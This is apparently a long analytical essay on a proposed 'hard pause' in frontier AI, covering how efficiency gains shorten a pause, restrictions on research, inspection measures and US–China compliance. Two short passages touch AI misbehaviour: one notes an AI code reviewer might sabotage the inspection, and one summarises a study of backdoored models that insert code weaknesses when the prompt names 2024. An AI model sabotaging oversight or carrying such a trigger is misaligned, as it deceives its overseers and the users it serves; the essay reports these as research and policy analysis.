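One reason is that loss also falls when a developer uses more computation, even if its methods don't improve. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) offers an explanation of this kind for the acceleration. gw suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem around March 2026. It could then apply two years of accumulated research at once and use computing power that had grown in the meantime. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but calls it the hypothesis to beat.

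If gw is right, the steep line shows a company catching up, and the rate should fall again. But catching up may not explain the whole increase. Loss has fallen by an average of about 0.06 a year since early 2024, still between two and three times the earlier rate. Larger training runs could explain some or all of that difference.

Even if OpenAI published the computation behind every model, analysts would need to know how loss responds to it. Studies of scaling usually find a relationship of this form:

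loss = floor + k × (computation × efficiency)^(−b)

The floor is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki lists this unknown floor among the difficulties of using loss as a safety measure. The value of the floor greatly affects g. Suppose that b is 0.15, a typical value, and that the loss falls from 0.6 to 0.444 in one year. Computation multiplied by efficiency has then grown about sevenfold if the floor is zero, and about 130-fold if the floor is 0.3. If the developer used four times as much computation as the year before, g would be 1.9 with a floor of zero and 33 with a floor of 0.3.

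The slow decline in OpenAI's loss before 2026 is just as hard to interpret. Developers can use a better method to train a stronger model or to train an equally strong one with less compute, and only the stronger model has a lower loss. Other evidence suggests that g was around 3 for much of that period, even though the loss hardly moved. Training efficiency may therefore have changed less than the sevenfold change in slope suggests.

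Loss also does not capture improvements made after pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which includes Anthropic's own loss curve, notes that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and reinforcement learning accounted for much of the gain.

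The causes of an earlier acceleration in capabilities, around the time o3 and similar models appeared, are also difficult to separate. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* links the acceleration to several changes that came within a few months of each other: models began to reason step by step, and developers used more reinforcement learning and gave models more computing power to answer each question. Some of these changes improved methods, and others used more chips. The acceleration did not appear on WeirdML V2, a programming test that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools.

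OpenAI's record is therefore weak evidence for any particular value of g, but it counts against the idea that pretraining was running out of improvements. Even gw's explanation includes two years of research progress that had not yet shown up in OpenAI's models. One METR employee, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks that a very large part of the recent acceleration comes from using computation more efficiently, not from using more of it. If so, estimates based on data up to 2023 are probably too low for 2026.

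### If the rate itself changes

The formula assumes that g stays the same for the whole pause, but there are signs that it may be rising. Anthropic's formal threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates research requires capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, takes the results of a METR investigation inside the company as evidence that Anthropic has already crossed it. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a burst of advances in training methods as early as 2027.

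Let a be the yearly rate at which ln g grows. The length of the pause is then

T = ln(1 + a × ln M ÷ ln g) ÷ a

where g is the rate at the start. Take M = 1,000 and g = 2 again, which give ten years if nothing changes. If ln g doubles every five years, the pause lasts 6.3 years, and if it doubles every two years, 4.3 years.

The formula is just as sensitive in the other direction. If ln g halves every five years, the improvements add up to a factor of only about 148, however long the pause lasts, and never use up a margin of 1,000. Whether researchers keep improving methods at all during a pause may therefore matter more than the exact value of g on the first day, and the pause itself would deprive them of large training runs.

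Extrapolation over ten years is also doubtful because of the size of the gains it implies. At g = 3, training an equivalent model after a ten-year pause would take 59,049 times less computation than it does today. Researchers achieved gains of roughly that size between 2012 and 2023, but they were testing new ideas on ever larger runs throughout, and one design change, the transformer, accounted for most of the improvement. Nobody knows whether another design change could bring a similar improvement.

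### A much shorter estimate

*Agreements Have a Clock* estimates a far shorter duration. It models a leading country and a follower six months behind, and calculates how long both would gain more from keeping an agreement than monitoring costs them. At first, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. After two years of pause, it would need less than six, because the paper assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months. With less time to respond, each government has to pay for closer monitoring. In the paper's example, the agreement stops being worth its cost after 18.9 months. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts 31.8 months, and if it costs twice as much, the agreement is not worth making.

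These numbers are illustrative, not estimates of real countries' capabilities. The difference from the ten-year figure comes largely from growth in computing power, which a hard pause would stop. In the paper's equations, the follower's research speeds up during a pause only because it gets more chips. If the number of chips stayed the same, the follower would need as long to catch up five years into the pause as on the first day.

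Stopping production has a similar benefit in the duration formula. If a violator's hidden stock of computing power doubled every six months, it would grow fourfold each year. With g at 2, the violator's shortfall would then shrink by a factor of eight every year, and a margin of 1,000 would last 3.3 years instead of ten. But the paper leaves out improvements in methods that researchers make during the pause without extra chips. With those included, the margin would still run out under a hard pause, but more slowly.

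### What a ten-year pause requires

The pause can last ten years only if g is no higher than the tenth root of M. The table gives this limit for secret programmes of different sizes, again assuming that it takes 400,000 H100s a year to train a model at today's frontier.

| H100s in the largest secret programme | M | Highest g for ten years, no wear | Highest g for ten years, 9% wear a year |
|---|---|---|---|
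| 20,000 | 20 | 1.35 | 1.5 |
| 4,000 | 100 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 400 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 400 | 1,000 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 40 | 10,000 | 2.5 | 2.8 |

Ten years is plausible if inspectors can keep every secret programme below about 1,000 chips and if efficiency no more than doubles each year. Doubling each year is below the central estimate for language models, but within its range of uncertainty. Growth that slow is more likely if a secret programme gains less than a frontier developer from new methods, or if the pause slows research. It is less likely if AI continues to speed up research, or if post-training can take an existing model past the frontier with little compute.

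At g = 3, hardware controls alone could not plausibly sustain a ten-year pause, because inspectors could not be sure of finding every group of seven chips, or even every group of twenty. At g = 10 or above, a ten-year pause is impossible, and a five-year pause is possible only if the largest secret programme has no more than four chips.

Shorter pauses are possible under a much wider range of assumptions. With 1,000 hidden chips and 9% wear, a pause would last about six years at g = 3, four years at g = 5 and almost three at g = 10. If the secret programme had 20,000 chips, the pause would last three years at g = 3 but little more than one at g = 10.

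## Would research into better training methods have to stop too?

Research into better training methods would probably have to stop too if the pause is to last ten years, because by most recent estimates these methods improve too fast for chip controls alone to sustain a pause that long. Research could probably continue during a pause of two or three years.

The hard pause is a rule about chips. Eichengreen and colleagues treat training efficiency as a factor in how long the pause would last, which suggests that they expect research to continue during it, though a plan that banned research could also allow for some continuing illegally. Other proposals explicitly limit research. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would restrict dangerous AI research as well as the scale of training, and the AI Futures Project wants a temporary pause in frontier research, according to Semafor.

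*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) argues for restricting more than chips. AI progress depends mainly on computing power, data and algorithms, so if governments control only computing power, the other two keep advancing. Delaying a training run also leaves a company's researchers free to improve the methods they will use when training resumes. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported one such delay, in which Anthropic put off pretraining its next model until at least January.

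### Large experiments or small ones

A freeze on chips will slow research into better training methods without any further rule if that research requires large experiments. If it needs only good ideas and a few chips, it will continue much as before.

People who build frontier models tend to stress the importance of large experiments because many ideas that work well in a small model fail in a big one, as Google's Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer explained in a 2025 interview that Scher cites. Companies also spend heavily on experiments. Epoch AI estimated that most of the computing OpenAI paid for in 2024 went to experiments rather than to the final training of the models it released. Gundlach's study, described in the previous section, found that the most valuable inventions save little computation until the training run is large.

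The best evidence on the other side comes from Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2025 Barnett listed 36 inventions that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3, and estimated how much computing each took to develop. About half took less than eight H100s, or about 10²¹ operations in total. One server could do that in under four days. Groups of chips that small fall below the draft treaty's monitoring threshold, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find them all.

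Barnett's count gives every invention equal weight, so the half that came from small machines may account for much less than half of the progress. It is also hard to know how much computing went into unpublished failed ideas. Among the inventions that did take a lot of computing, the amount used doubled every year.

The history of the transformer supports both sides. The Google researchers who introduced it in 2017 trained their largest model in three and a half days on a single server with eight chips, all much slower than an H100. But the transformer's advantage grows with scale, so it took larger machines to show how much it was worth. A freeze on chips would therefore leave researchers with plenty of ideas but make it harder to tell which ones to use.

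Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the dependence directly in 2025. They collected data on computing and staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and estimated how easily a company can replace one with the other. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution, σ. A simple version of the formula, which gives computing and labour equal weight, is

research speed = (½ × Cʳ + ½ × Lʳ)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

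C is the computing available for experiments and L is the research labour, both relative to today. When σ is close to zero, whichever is scarcer sets the speed. When σ is well above one, plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other.

Whitfill and Wu's basic model gave σ = 2.58. They then assumed that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the company's best model, so a given amount of computing allows fewer of them each year. Under that assumption, the same data gave a σ of about zero. Data from four companies over ten years are too limited to show which assumption is right.

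The table applies the formula to a pause that removes 90% of the computing for experiments. The last column is for the same pause with 100 times as much research labour, which AI models might supply. The figures are illustrative.

| σ | Research speed after a 90% cut in computing | Same cut, 100 times as much labour |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.10 of today's | 0.10 of today's |
| 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
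| 1 | 0.32 | 3.2 times today's |
| 2.58 | 0.46 | 33 times today's |

If people do the research, the cut slows it by more than half in every row. If AI does most of it, research could run at a tenth of today's speed or many times faster, depending on a number that nobody has measured well. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group, argues that many AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips, for example by designing smaller experiments and stopping unpromising ones early. Scher concludes that public evidence is not enough to determine how far computing limits frontier research.

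In the first months, a halt in chip production would not reduce the computing available for experiments, let alone by 90%, and might even increase it. Companies that could no longer train frontier models would have many thousands of idle training chips, which their researchers could use for experiments. Experiments would become scarce only when governments monitored those chips or replaced them with inference-only ones, as Krueger proposes.

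### Approved models as researchers

Under a pause agreed now, people could still use the chips that the hard pause allows to run models that can do some of the research themselves, whereas a pause agreed in 2016 would have had to deal only with human researchers.

Under the assumptions of the first section, one chip produces about 200 tokens per second from a trillion-weight model. One per cent of the world's 20.2 million chips could run about 400,000 copies of the model, each writing 100 tokens per second. By comparison, Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have skills relevant to frontier AI development. The copies would all have the same blind spots, so they would be worth far less than the same number of different scientists, but they could still do a great deal of programming and analysis.

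In August 2025, 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers told a company survey that they used Claude in about 60% of their work and that it made them about 50% more productive. People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In a METR trial earlier that year, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them 20% faster when the tools had made them 19% slower. The evidence from 2026 is stronger because Anthropic's filing and METR's investigation, both described in the previous section, concern the pace of progress itself. Scher wrote in June that humans were still important to AI research, but he expects AI to do a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time an agreement takes effect.

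Two published cases show how this work is done. In May 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which Gemini models propose changes to a program and automatic tests determine which are kept. It made an important calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left a coding agent running for about two days to improve the training code for a small language model. The agent tried roughly 700 changes and kept about 20. Together they cut the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 on one eight-chip server from 2.02 hours to 1.80. This 11% gain on a small model is weak evidence about frontier training, but the agent needed very little hardware to achieve it.

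In both cases the weights of the model doing the research stayed fixed, so an inference-only chip could have run it. But Karpathy's agent had to train hundreds of small models to test its changes, and a hardwired chip can't do that. Under a hard pause, then, AI labour would be plentiful, but experiments would depend on the remaining training chips. Whether research sped up would depend on σ and on how many of those chips were left.

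### Limits on what approved models may do

The authority that approves models could refuse any that are good at AI research. Scher's list of measures includes preventing the development and spread of such models, but it may be too late for this, because models already on sale can write and improve training code. It would also be hard to remove that skill without making the models worse at programming and mathematics, which many customers pay for. Anyone can download the weights of some capable models, and *The Closing Window* rates the release of autonomous models as "almost impossible" to reverse.

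Another option is to let companies use only older models for research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper that models the risks of different development schedules, describes a proposal from the AI Futures Project for a nine-month lag on the models used in AI research. A lag makes sense while new models keep arriving, but nine months into a pause, even the best approved model would be old enough to use, and the lag would no longer restrict anything. A pause would instead need a fixed list of models allowed for research. Amodei's second essay includes a principle aimed at the same danger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists it as a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

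Companies could also use classifiers, programs that read requests and answers and block forbidden ones. Anthropic has used them against requests for help with biological weapons since 2025. Such requests are rare, whereas thousands of programmers ask for help with ordinary machine-learning code every day. If people sent 100 million programming requests a day and a classifier wrongly flagged one in a thousand, reviewers would face 100,000 false alarms daily. A determined researcher could also split a project into harmless-looking pieces. The most capable users are the AI companies' own staff, and their employers control the classifiers, so outside inspectors would need access to the companies' internal systems.

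Scher points out that watching AI models raises fewer legal and moral objections than watching people. But models are easy to copy and harder to find than human researchers, especially small models that run on a home computer. Limits on use would therefore work best on large services, and controls on the chips used for experiments would have to cover what those limits miss.

### How inspectors could check on research

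Scher's paper leaves open which research should be illegal, but uses the draft treaty as an example. The treaty's restrictions would fall mainly on research likely to advance frontier or general-purpose AI, and possibly on the design of AI chips. Governments might also ban work that makes cheating easier, such as methods for training on scattered chips. The treaty separates banned research from controlled research, which could continue under monitoring. OpenAI and Anthropic could keep serving their existing models but could not try to invent better ones.

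The paper then lists 28 measures and ranks them informally by their benefits and drawbacks within four groups. For companies that have declared themselves, Scher gives the highest priority to having an AI system read all the code, and perhaps the experiment logs and research documents too. The system could report only suspected violations, so that human inspectors never saw the company's secrets. But inspectors would have to make sure that every piece of code was reviewed and that nobody had tricked the AI, which might even sabotage the review itself.

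Other measures for declared companies rely on people. Inspectors could work inside a company full-time, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Employees from different divisions could regularly sign statements that no banned research was under way, so a company hiding research would need several of them to lie. Inspectors could also test the company's models from time to time for unexplained improvements. These tests seem especially useful because even a company that hid its research perfectly would find it hard to use the results unnoticed.

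For known chips, inspectors could examine training jobs for new methods and read the models' outputs. These checks would be more intrusive than the chip-use verification described earlier, which they would add to, because inspectors would need to understand the work as well as measure it. Restricting chips to approved models, the central idea of the hard pause, ranks last of the five measures in this group. The ranking reflects how much development each measure still needs, so a low-ranked measure could still work once developed.

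Secret projects are the hardest to find, because chips and data centres are the only part of AI research with a notable physical trace, and research needs relatively few of them. Scher puts whistleblowers first among the ways to find such projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. For someone inside a state programme, asylum for the whole family might matter more than money. Inspectors could also demand to search a suspected site at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members the right to request such inspections, but no country has ever used it, which suggests that governments may hesitate to accuse one another. Scher also includes lie detectors, but concedes that scientists have not shown them to be reliable for screening.

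A ban could work even if inspectors missed much of the research, because most people and companies obey the law and investors would stay away. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Such a fall would make a pause much longer. With 20,000 chips in one secret programme and a threefold gain in efficiency each year, the pause in the previous section lasted 2.7 years. If a 90% fall in effort made progress ten times slower, it would last 27 years. If progress were proportional to the square root of effort, it would last 8.6 years, still longer than the 5.5 years that governments would get by finding all but 1,000 of the hidden chips.

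Scher's guess is probably too hopeful about AI labour and state programmes. The threat of prison deters professors and start-ups, but a government protects the scientists in its own secret laboratory, and the threat doesn't limit how many copies of a model that laboratory runs. However, secret programmes also use other people's discoveries. Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because there would be worse algorithms to steal. Similarly, a ban that stopped only open and commercial research would force a secret programme to make more of its own discoveries.

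### Scientific freedom

A new training method is often a few lines of mathematics. Banning research into such methods would mean punishing people for working something out or telling others about it. The American government tried to control mathematical software in the 1990s, when it restricted exports of strong encryption software under the same rules as weapons. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish, and in 1999 a federal appeals court held that encryption source code could be protected speech. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules in 2000, after the software had spread widely.

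It would also be difficult to say where frontier research begins. The transformer first appeared in a paper about machine translation, so a rule against research into general-purpose AI could easily have allowed it. A rule broad enough to cover the next advance of that kind would also cover work on weather forecasting, protein structure and medical images, which use many of the same methods. Researchers in those fields might abandon legal projects for fear of breaking the rule.

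Supporters of restrictions can point to existing limits on science. American law treats some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone produces it, and in 2014 the US government began a three-year pause in funding for certain experiments that make viruses more dangerous. AI companies already keep many of their best methods secret, so a review before publication would change less for them than for universities. But the nuclear and virus rules cover narrow fields, and a ban on AI methods would affect far more people. The virus rule also only withheld public money and did not make the experiments a crime.

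Governments could reduce the harm to science by restricting only declared companies and large experiments, leaving theory and small academic projects unrestricted. This version is the easiest to defend, and it would stop the experiments that show which ideas work at scale. Barnett's results suggest that researchers would still make many useful inventions under these limits. The choice depends on how long the pause has to last. A few years of slower progress would be worth having even if those inventions continued, but a ten-year pause might require broader and more intrusive restrictions.

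### Safety research

The same restrictions could stop research into making AI safe, which is many supporters' reason for wanting a pause. Carlsmith names three things that make advanced AI development safer: progress in safety methods, the ability to judge risks, and the ability to hold development back. A badly designed ban would make it easier to hold development back but harder to improve safety methods and judge risks.

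Safety researchers often need to train models. In a 2024 study, Anthropic researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. They found that standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Nobody could do that experiment on a chip with fixed weights. If the chip output only text, researchers also couldn't study the model's internal calculations.

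Some safety work also makes models more capable. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train a system from human judgements about which of two behaviours was better. They wanted a way to teach AI goals that people find hard to specify. Five years later the same technique helped turn OpenAI's language models into ChatGPT. A reviewer of such a proposal today would have good reasons both to approve it and to ban it.

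*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* shows why this matters for a hard pause in particular. In its model, companies run some risk every month simply by having a powerful AI system. If computing power isn't growing and nobody learns anything about safety during the pause, the pause only adds

extra risk = length of the pause × monthly risk from the existing model

The result assumes that development later resumes along the same path. A pause that ended with better safety methods could reduce the total risk, so researchers would need permission and chips to develop them during the pause.

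Approved models could help with safety research, but a classifier that blocked AI research would also block much of that work. Lifland does not expect researchers to be confident within a year or two about how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help, so an exemption for safety research might have to stay secure for many years.

The most practical arrangement is probably a reserve of training chips in monitored buildings, open only to approved safety projects. The AI Futures Project's options for slower development include a related rule that at least 25% of computing go to published safety research. In a pause, the reserve could be much smaller. Ten thousand H100s would be about 0.05% of the world's chips and could do about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations a year, enough for many experiments. That is about one-fortieth of the computing the previous section assumed for training a model at today's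 frontier. If efficiency tripled every year, the same reserve could train such a model about three and a half years into the pause, so governments would have to shrink the reserve or guard it more closely each year.

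## Would the United States and China keep to a pause?

The United States and China could plausibly keep to a pause as long as each expected to catch the other cheating in time to respond. Getting them to agree to one would be harder. In the autumn of 2026, their officials were discussing how to warn each other about AI accidents but had not committed to slowing development.

Eichengreen and colleagues rely on the halt in chip production to address the two countries' fear of falling behind. Such a pause can survive the rivalry only if each government can see that the other's factories have stopped, a secret programme would need a long time to make meaningful progress, and a government that discovered one would act before it was finished.

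### Why rivals might comply

A government that fears falling behind is tempted to cheat, but it also has a strong reason to want its rival to stop. It will accept limits more readily if it can check that its rival is keeping to them too, and chip factories are easier to check than promises about training. Krueger argues that a government would have to hide a large number of existing chips, or make new ones undetected, to keep training in secret.

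China would have more trouble checking than the United States would, because most of the chip factories are in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as part of China. Taiwan's government would not welcome Chinese inspectors at TSMC, and Beijing would object to a treaty that Taiwan signed as a state. An international inspectorate could avoid both problems. The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected Taiwan's nuclear sites for decades, although Taiwan has not been a member since the early 1970s.

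A successful cheat would also gain less than today. Suppose a secret programme with 1,000 hidden H100s eventually trained a better model. If all the chips made during the pause had their weights wired in, none of them could run the new model. On the first section's assumptions, the programme's own chips could run about 2,000 copies, each writing 100 tokens per second. That might be enough to help design a weapon, but far too few to transform an economy or an army. The gain from cheating would be much larger if 2,000 copies could quickly design a far more capable model.

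### When restraint pays

Scher and colleagues made verification a central part of their draft treaty because the parties do not trust each other. A small game with made-up payoffs shows how much verification such parties might need.

Suppose a country values mutual restraint at 5, victory through undetected cheating at 10, and being caught at −5. If p is the chance that the other side detects the cheating in time to respond, then cheating is worth, on average,

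10 × (1 − p) − 5 × p = 10 − 15p

Restraint is worth more when p is above one third. In general,

detection needed = (victory − restraint) ÷ (victory − being caught)

Inspectors could therefore miss more than half of all violations and still deter a country with these payoffs. But whether a country would keep to a pause depends on what its leaders believe about the AI race and the dangers of AI.

| What the leaders believe | Restraint | Victory | Being caught | Detection needed |
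|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | 5 | 10 | −5 | 33% |
| They would probably win the open race that followed a breach | 5 | 10 | 3 | 71% |
| AI is not very dangerous, so a pause mostly wastes its benefits | 2 | 10 | −5 | 53% |
| The secret model has a 5% chance of causing a disaster worth −50 | 5 | 7 | −5 | 17% |
| The secret model has a 10% chance of causing that disaster | 5 | 4 | −5 | None |

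A country that expects to win an open race has little to lose from being caught cheating, because getting caught only starts that race. Leaders who fear the technology itself need much less monitoring. If they put the chance of disaster above about 8%, they would value restraint more than cheating, even if nobody could detect the cheating.

Suspicion of the other side makes restraint less attractive. Suppose losing to a secret programme is worth −10, and a government thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival is running one. Restraint is then worth 3.5 instead of 5, and the chance of detection needed to deter the government from cheating rises from 33% to 43%. The rival may notice that the government has become harder to deter and grow more suspicious in turn. Inspections therefore have to catch cheating and also reassure a government that is complying that its rival is too.

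### Agreement is harder than compliance

Both governments must prefer a pause to an open race before cheating becomes an issue. Suppose a government values a pause at 5, winning the race at 10 and losing it at −10, and gives itself a chance w of winning. The race is then worth 20w − 10, so the government prefers it to a pause when w is above 75%. If the two governments agreed about the odds, at most one would prefer to race. But if each believed it had an 80% chance of winning, neither would sign, even though they could not both be right. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon similarly argued that rivals can go to war despite a bargain that would suit them both, because each has private information about its own strength and a reason to exaggerate it.

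Fear of disaster has a large effect here too. If an open race had a 2% chance of ending in a disaster worth −50 to everyone, a government with an 80% chance of winning would value the race at about 4.9 and narrowly prefer the pause. A government certain of winning would prefer the pause only if it put the chance of disaster above about 8%.

josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, uses game theory to explain why slowing down alone doesn't work, and then imagines the two countries adopting verification after a "warning shot", meaning a serious accident that falls short of catastrophe. In terms of the game, an accident would change leaders' beliefs about the danger without making anyone more trustworthy. It could make a deal possible quickly, though probably in a hurry and with little time to design inspections.

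Reaching an agreement also requires many decisions at once, about the permitted level of training, the chips each side must surrender and who inspects them. Staying in the pause requires much less once the factories have switched to other products. A government that wanted to leave would have to find training chips before it gained anything.

The United States would also find it hard to make a lasting commitment, because a treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the Senate and a later president can usually abandon a less formal agreement. A pause that lasted until the end of 2036 would have to survive three presidential elections. Chinese negotiators will remember that the United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear agreement. Public support could make another withdrawal less likely. In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC that josefely cites, 64% of American adults thought AI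 was developing too fast, and Krueger reports that most Americans would support American companies pausing alone until Congress acts. But opinion could change once people saw the downsides of a pause.

### A treaty designed around breakout time

The negotiators of the 2015 Iran agreement, the model for *AI breakout time*, first decided they wanted a year's warning, then chose limits that would provide it. They cut Iran's installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,100 and its stock of enriched uranium to 300 kilograms. Iran could delay inspectors at a suspected site for at most 24 days. If Iran broke the agreement, no member of the Security Council could veto the return of United Nations sanctions.

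The same method gives a limit for chips:

training chips a country may have = chip-years needed to pass the permitted level ÷ warning time in years

If a model at today's frontier takes 400,000 H100s one year to train, as assumed earlier, then ensuring a year's warning would require limiting each country to 400,000 H100s. The limit has to include declared chips as well as hidden ones, because a country could expel the inspectors and break the pause openly. If the 1.12 million Chinese-owned AI chips were all as fast as H100s and shared the work perfectly, they could finish the training run in about four months. The roughly 15 million chips owned by the big American companies could finish it in ten days.

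To provide a year's warning, China would have to give up nearly two thirds of its chips and the American companies about 97% of theirs. If training efficiency doubled every year, the limit would also have to halve every year. A pause would be most fragile in its first months or years, before owners had replaced their old chips, because either country could leave and quickly pass the frontier.

For secret programmes, the calculation depends on how quickly inspectors find them. Suppose governments need three months to respond once inspectors notice a secret training run. If inspectors have a 10% chance of noticing it each month, breakout time must be at least seven months to reach the one-third chance of detection in the original game. If they have a 2% chance, it must be at least 23 months. If breakout time halves every year, it falls from 23 months to seven in less than two years, so raising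 the monthly chance of detection fivefold would add less than two years to a pause. Starting with fewer hidden chips could add more.

Three months is an optimistic estimate for the response. The United States publicly accused Russia in July 2014 of testing a missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but didn't leave the treaty until August 2019. A response that slow would come too late to stop a training run that takes a year. The parties to a pause could shorten the delay by agreeing on penalties in advance, as the Iran agreement did with sanctions. They would still have to agree on what counted as proof, which is difficult when the evidence comes from spies.

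A hard pause also makes it slower to respond by restarting training, because a country that had scrapped its training chips would need months to make new ones. Each country could keep a sealed reserve of these chips, but the reserve would count towards the limit, since its owner could use it to break out.

The post describes Iran as a much more difficult and untrustworthy adversary than China, which has historically had far better relations with the United States. That is a reason to expect easier negotiations with China, but punishing it would be much harder. The United States could cut Iran off from most of the world's banks at little cost to itself. When it raised tariffs on China in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many industries depend on. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the White House was still trying to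 get shipments back to appropriate levels in September 2026.

### Amodei's objection and the view from Washington

The first reason Amodei gave on 30 November for opposing a pause was that authoritarian states must not build AI first. On this view, losing to China is far worse than coming second in an ordinary technological competition. If losing scores −50 in the game, the same as an AI disaster, a 10% chance that China is cheating reduces the expected value of restraint from 5 to −0.5. A country would then prefer to race if it thought its chance of winning was above about 83%.

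The objection is stronger if Chinese cheating is harder to detect than American cheating, which it probably is. Employees of American AI companies sign open letters and talk to reporters, while a Chinese engineer who spoke to foreign inspectors would risk prison. The Soviet Union also set a discouraging precedent when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then built a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments suspected it existed but learned its size only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

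That convention had no inspections, and a germ laboratory doesn't need equipment that only a few factories in the world can make. A hard pause would start from a much stronger position. But after years of improvement in training methods, an AI laboratory would be almost as easy to hide as a germ laboratory. Amodei's objection is therefore weaker against a pause of two or three years than against one of ten.

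The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* doubts China's intentions more directly. Its author, formerly the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia, writes that the Chinese government has long sought a dialogue on AI safety but is not very willing to make robust commitments and keep them. China's suspension of nuclear arms-control talks with the United States in July 2024, over American weapons sales to Taiwan, gives this some support. But China's reluctance is a stronger reason to doubt that there will be an agreement than to doubt the hard pause itself, whose inspections are meant to work on an unwilling party.

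American leaders are not obviously more willing to pause. The Chinese commentary outlet 功夫财经 (Gongfu Finance) collected their reactions to the companies' September appeal in *三大巨头，紧急刹车* (2026), roughly "Three giants slam on the brakes". Trump told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because whoever wins at AI wins. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that the country would lose the race if Congress rushed to make rules. David Sacks, who formerly led White House AI policy, told the companies that because they were the frontier, the simplest way to avoid building superintelligence was for them to agree not to build it.

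Trump has also repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). In the game, a pause is least attractive to a leader who expects to win and sees little danger. Better inspections would do little to change such a leader's mind, because they make a pause safer to join but not more desirable.

Most analysts expected little from the Trump–Xi summit in Washington that September. A former Trump administration official told Politico that no AI deal was possible and perhaps never would be, according to Goddard (2026), in *Don’t Expect an AI Deal from Trump-Xi Summit*. Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, also predicted little agreement. In Time, Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*, thought a sweeping slowdown unlikely but saw a possible opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks.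 The full headline of the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) adds that nobody should count them out either. These forecasts proved broadly right, but the leaders' unwillingness to sign a pause this year is weak evidence about whether their countries would keep to one they had signed.

### Permanent second place

China has another reason to refuse. The Lawfare article *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept any deal to slow or stop frontier AI development that leaves it permanently in second place.

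Amodei's September essay shows why Beijing might suspect that such a place is being prepared for it. 功夫财经 summarises the essay as arguing that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows, so they should first extend that lead by withholding advanced chips, stopping smugglers and preventing the copying or theft of models. Amodei thought this could widen the American lead significantly within three to five years. The commentator paraphrases this as an offer to slow down, but only if China first lets the United States get far ahead. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, had already warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Neither is an official statement, but a state-affiliated account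 is unlikely to stray far from what officials think.

A hard pause would confirm part of this suspicion. It would stop both countries' stocks of training chips from growing while American companies had more than ten times as many as Chinese companies. If the pause collapsed before owners had replaced those chips, the United States would resume training with a huge advantage.

The gap between the two countries' best models is much smaller, a matter of months. Whether the gap closed would depend on how the agreement defined the permitted level. If the level were the same for everyone and companies could still train up to it on monitored chips, Chinese developers would probably catch up within a year or so, helped by American models' published methods and by the answers those models give. China's models would then be as good as America's, though China would still be second in chips. American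 officials would object to this outcome because the United States would have given up its lead in the models that people use.

Inference-only chips might also suit China better than today's chips do. Taalas made its hardwired HC1, which needs no high-bandwidth memory, on an older TSMC process that is not far ahead of what SMIC can already do. Even if SMIC struggled to make such large dies, China would have a better chance of supplying itself in a world that ran on hardwired chips than in one that depended on Nvidia's latest products.

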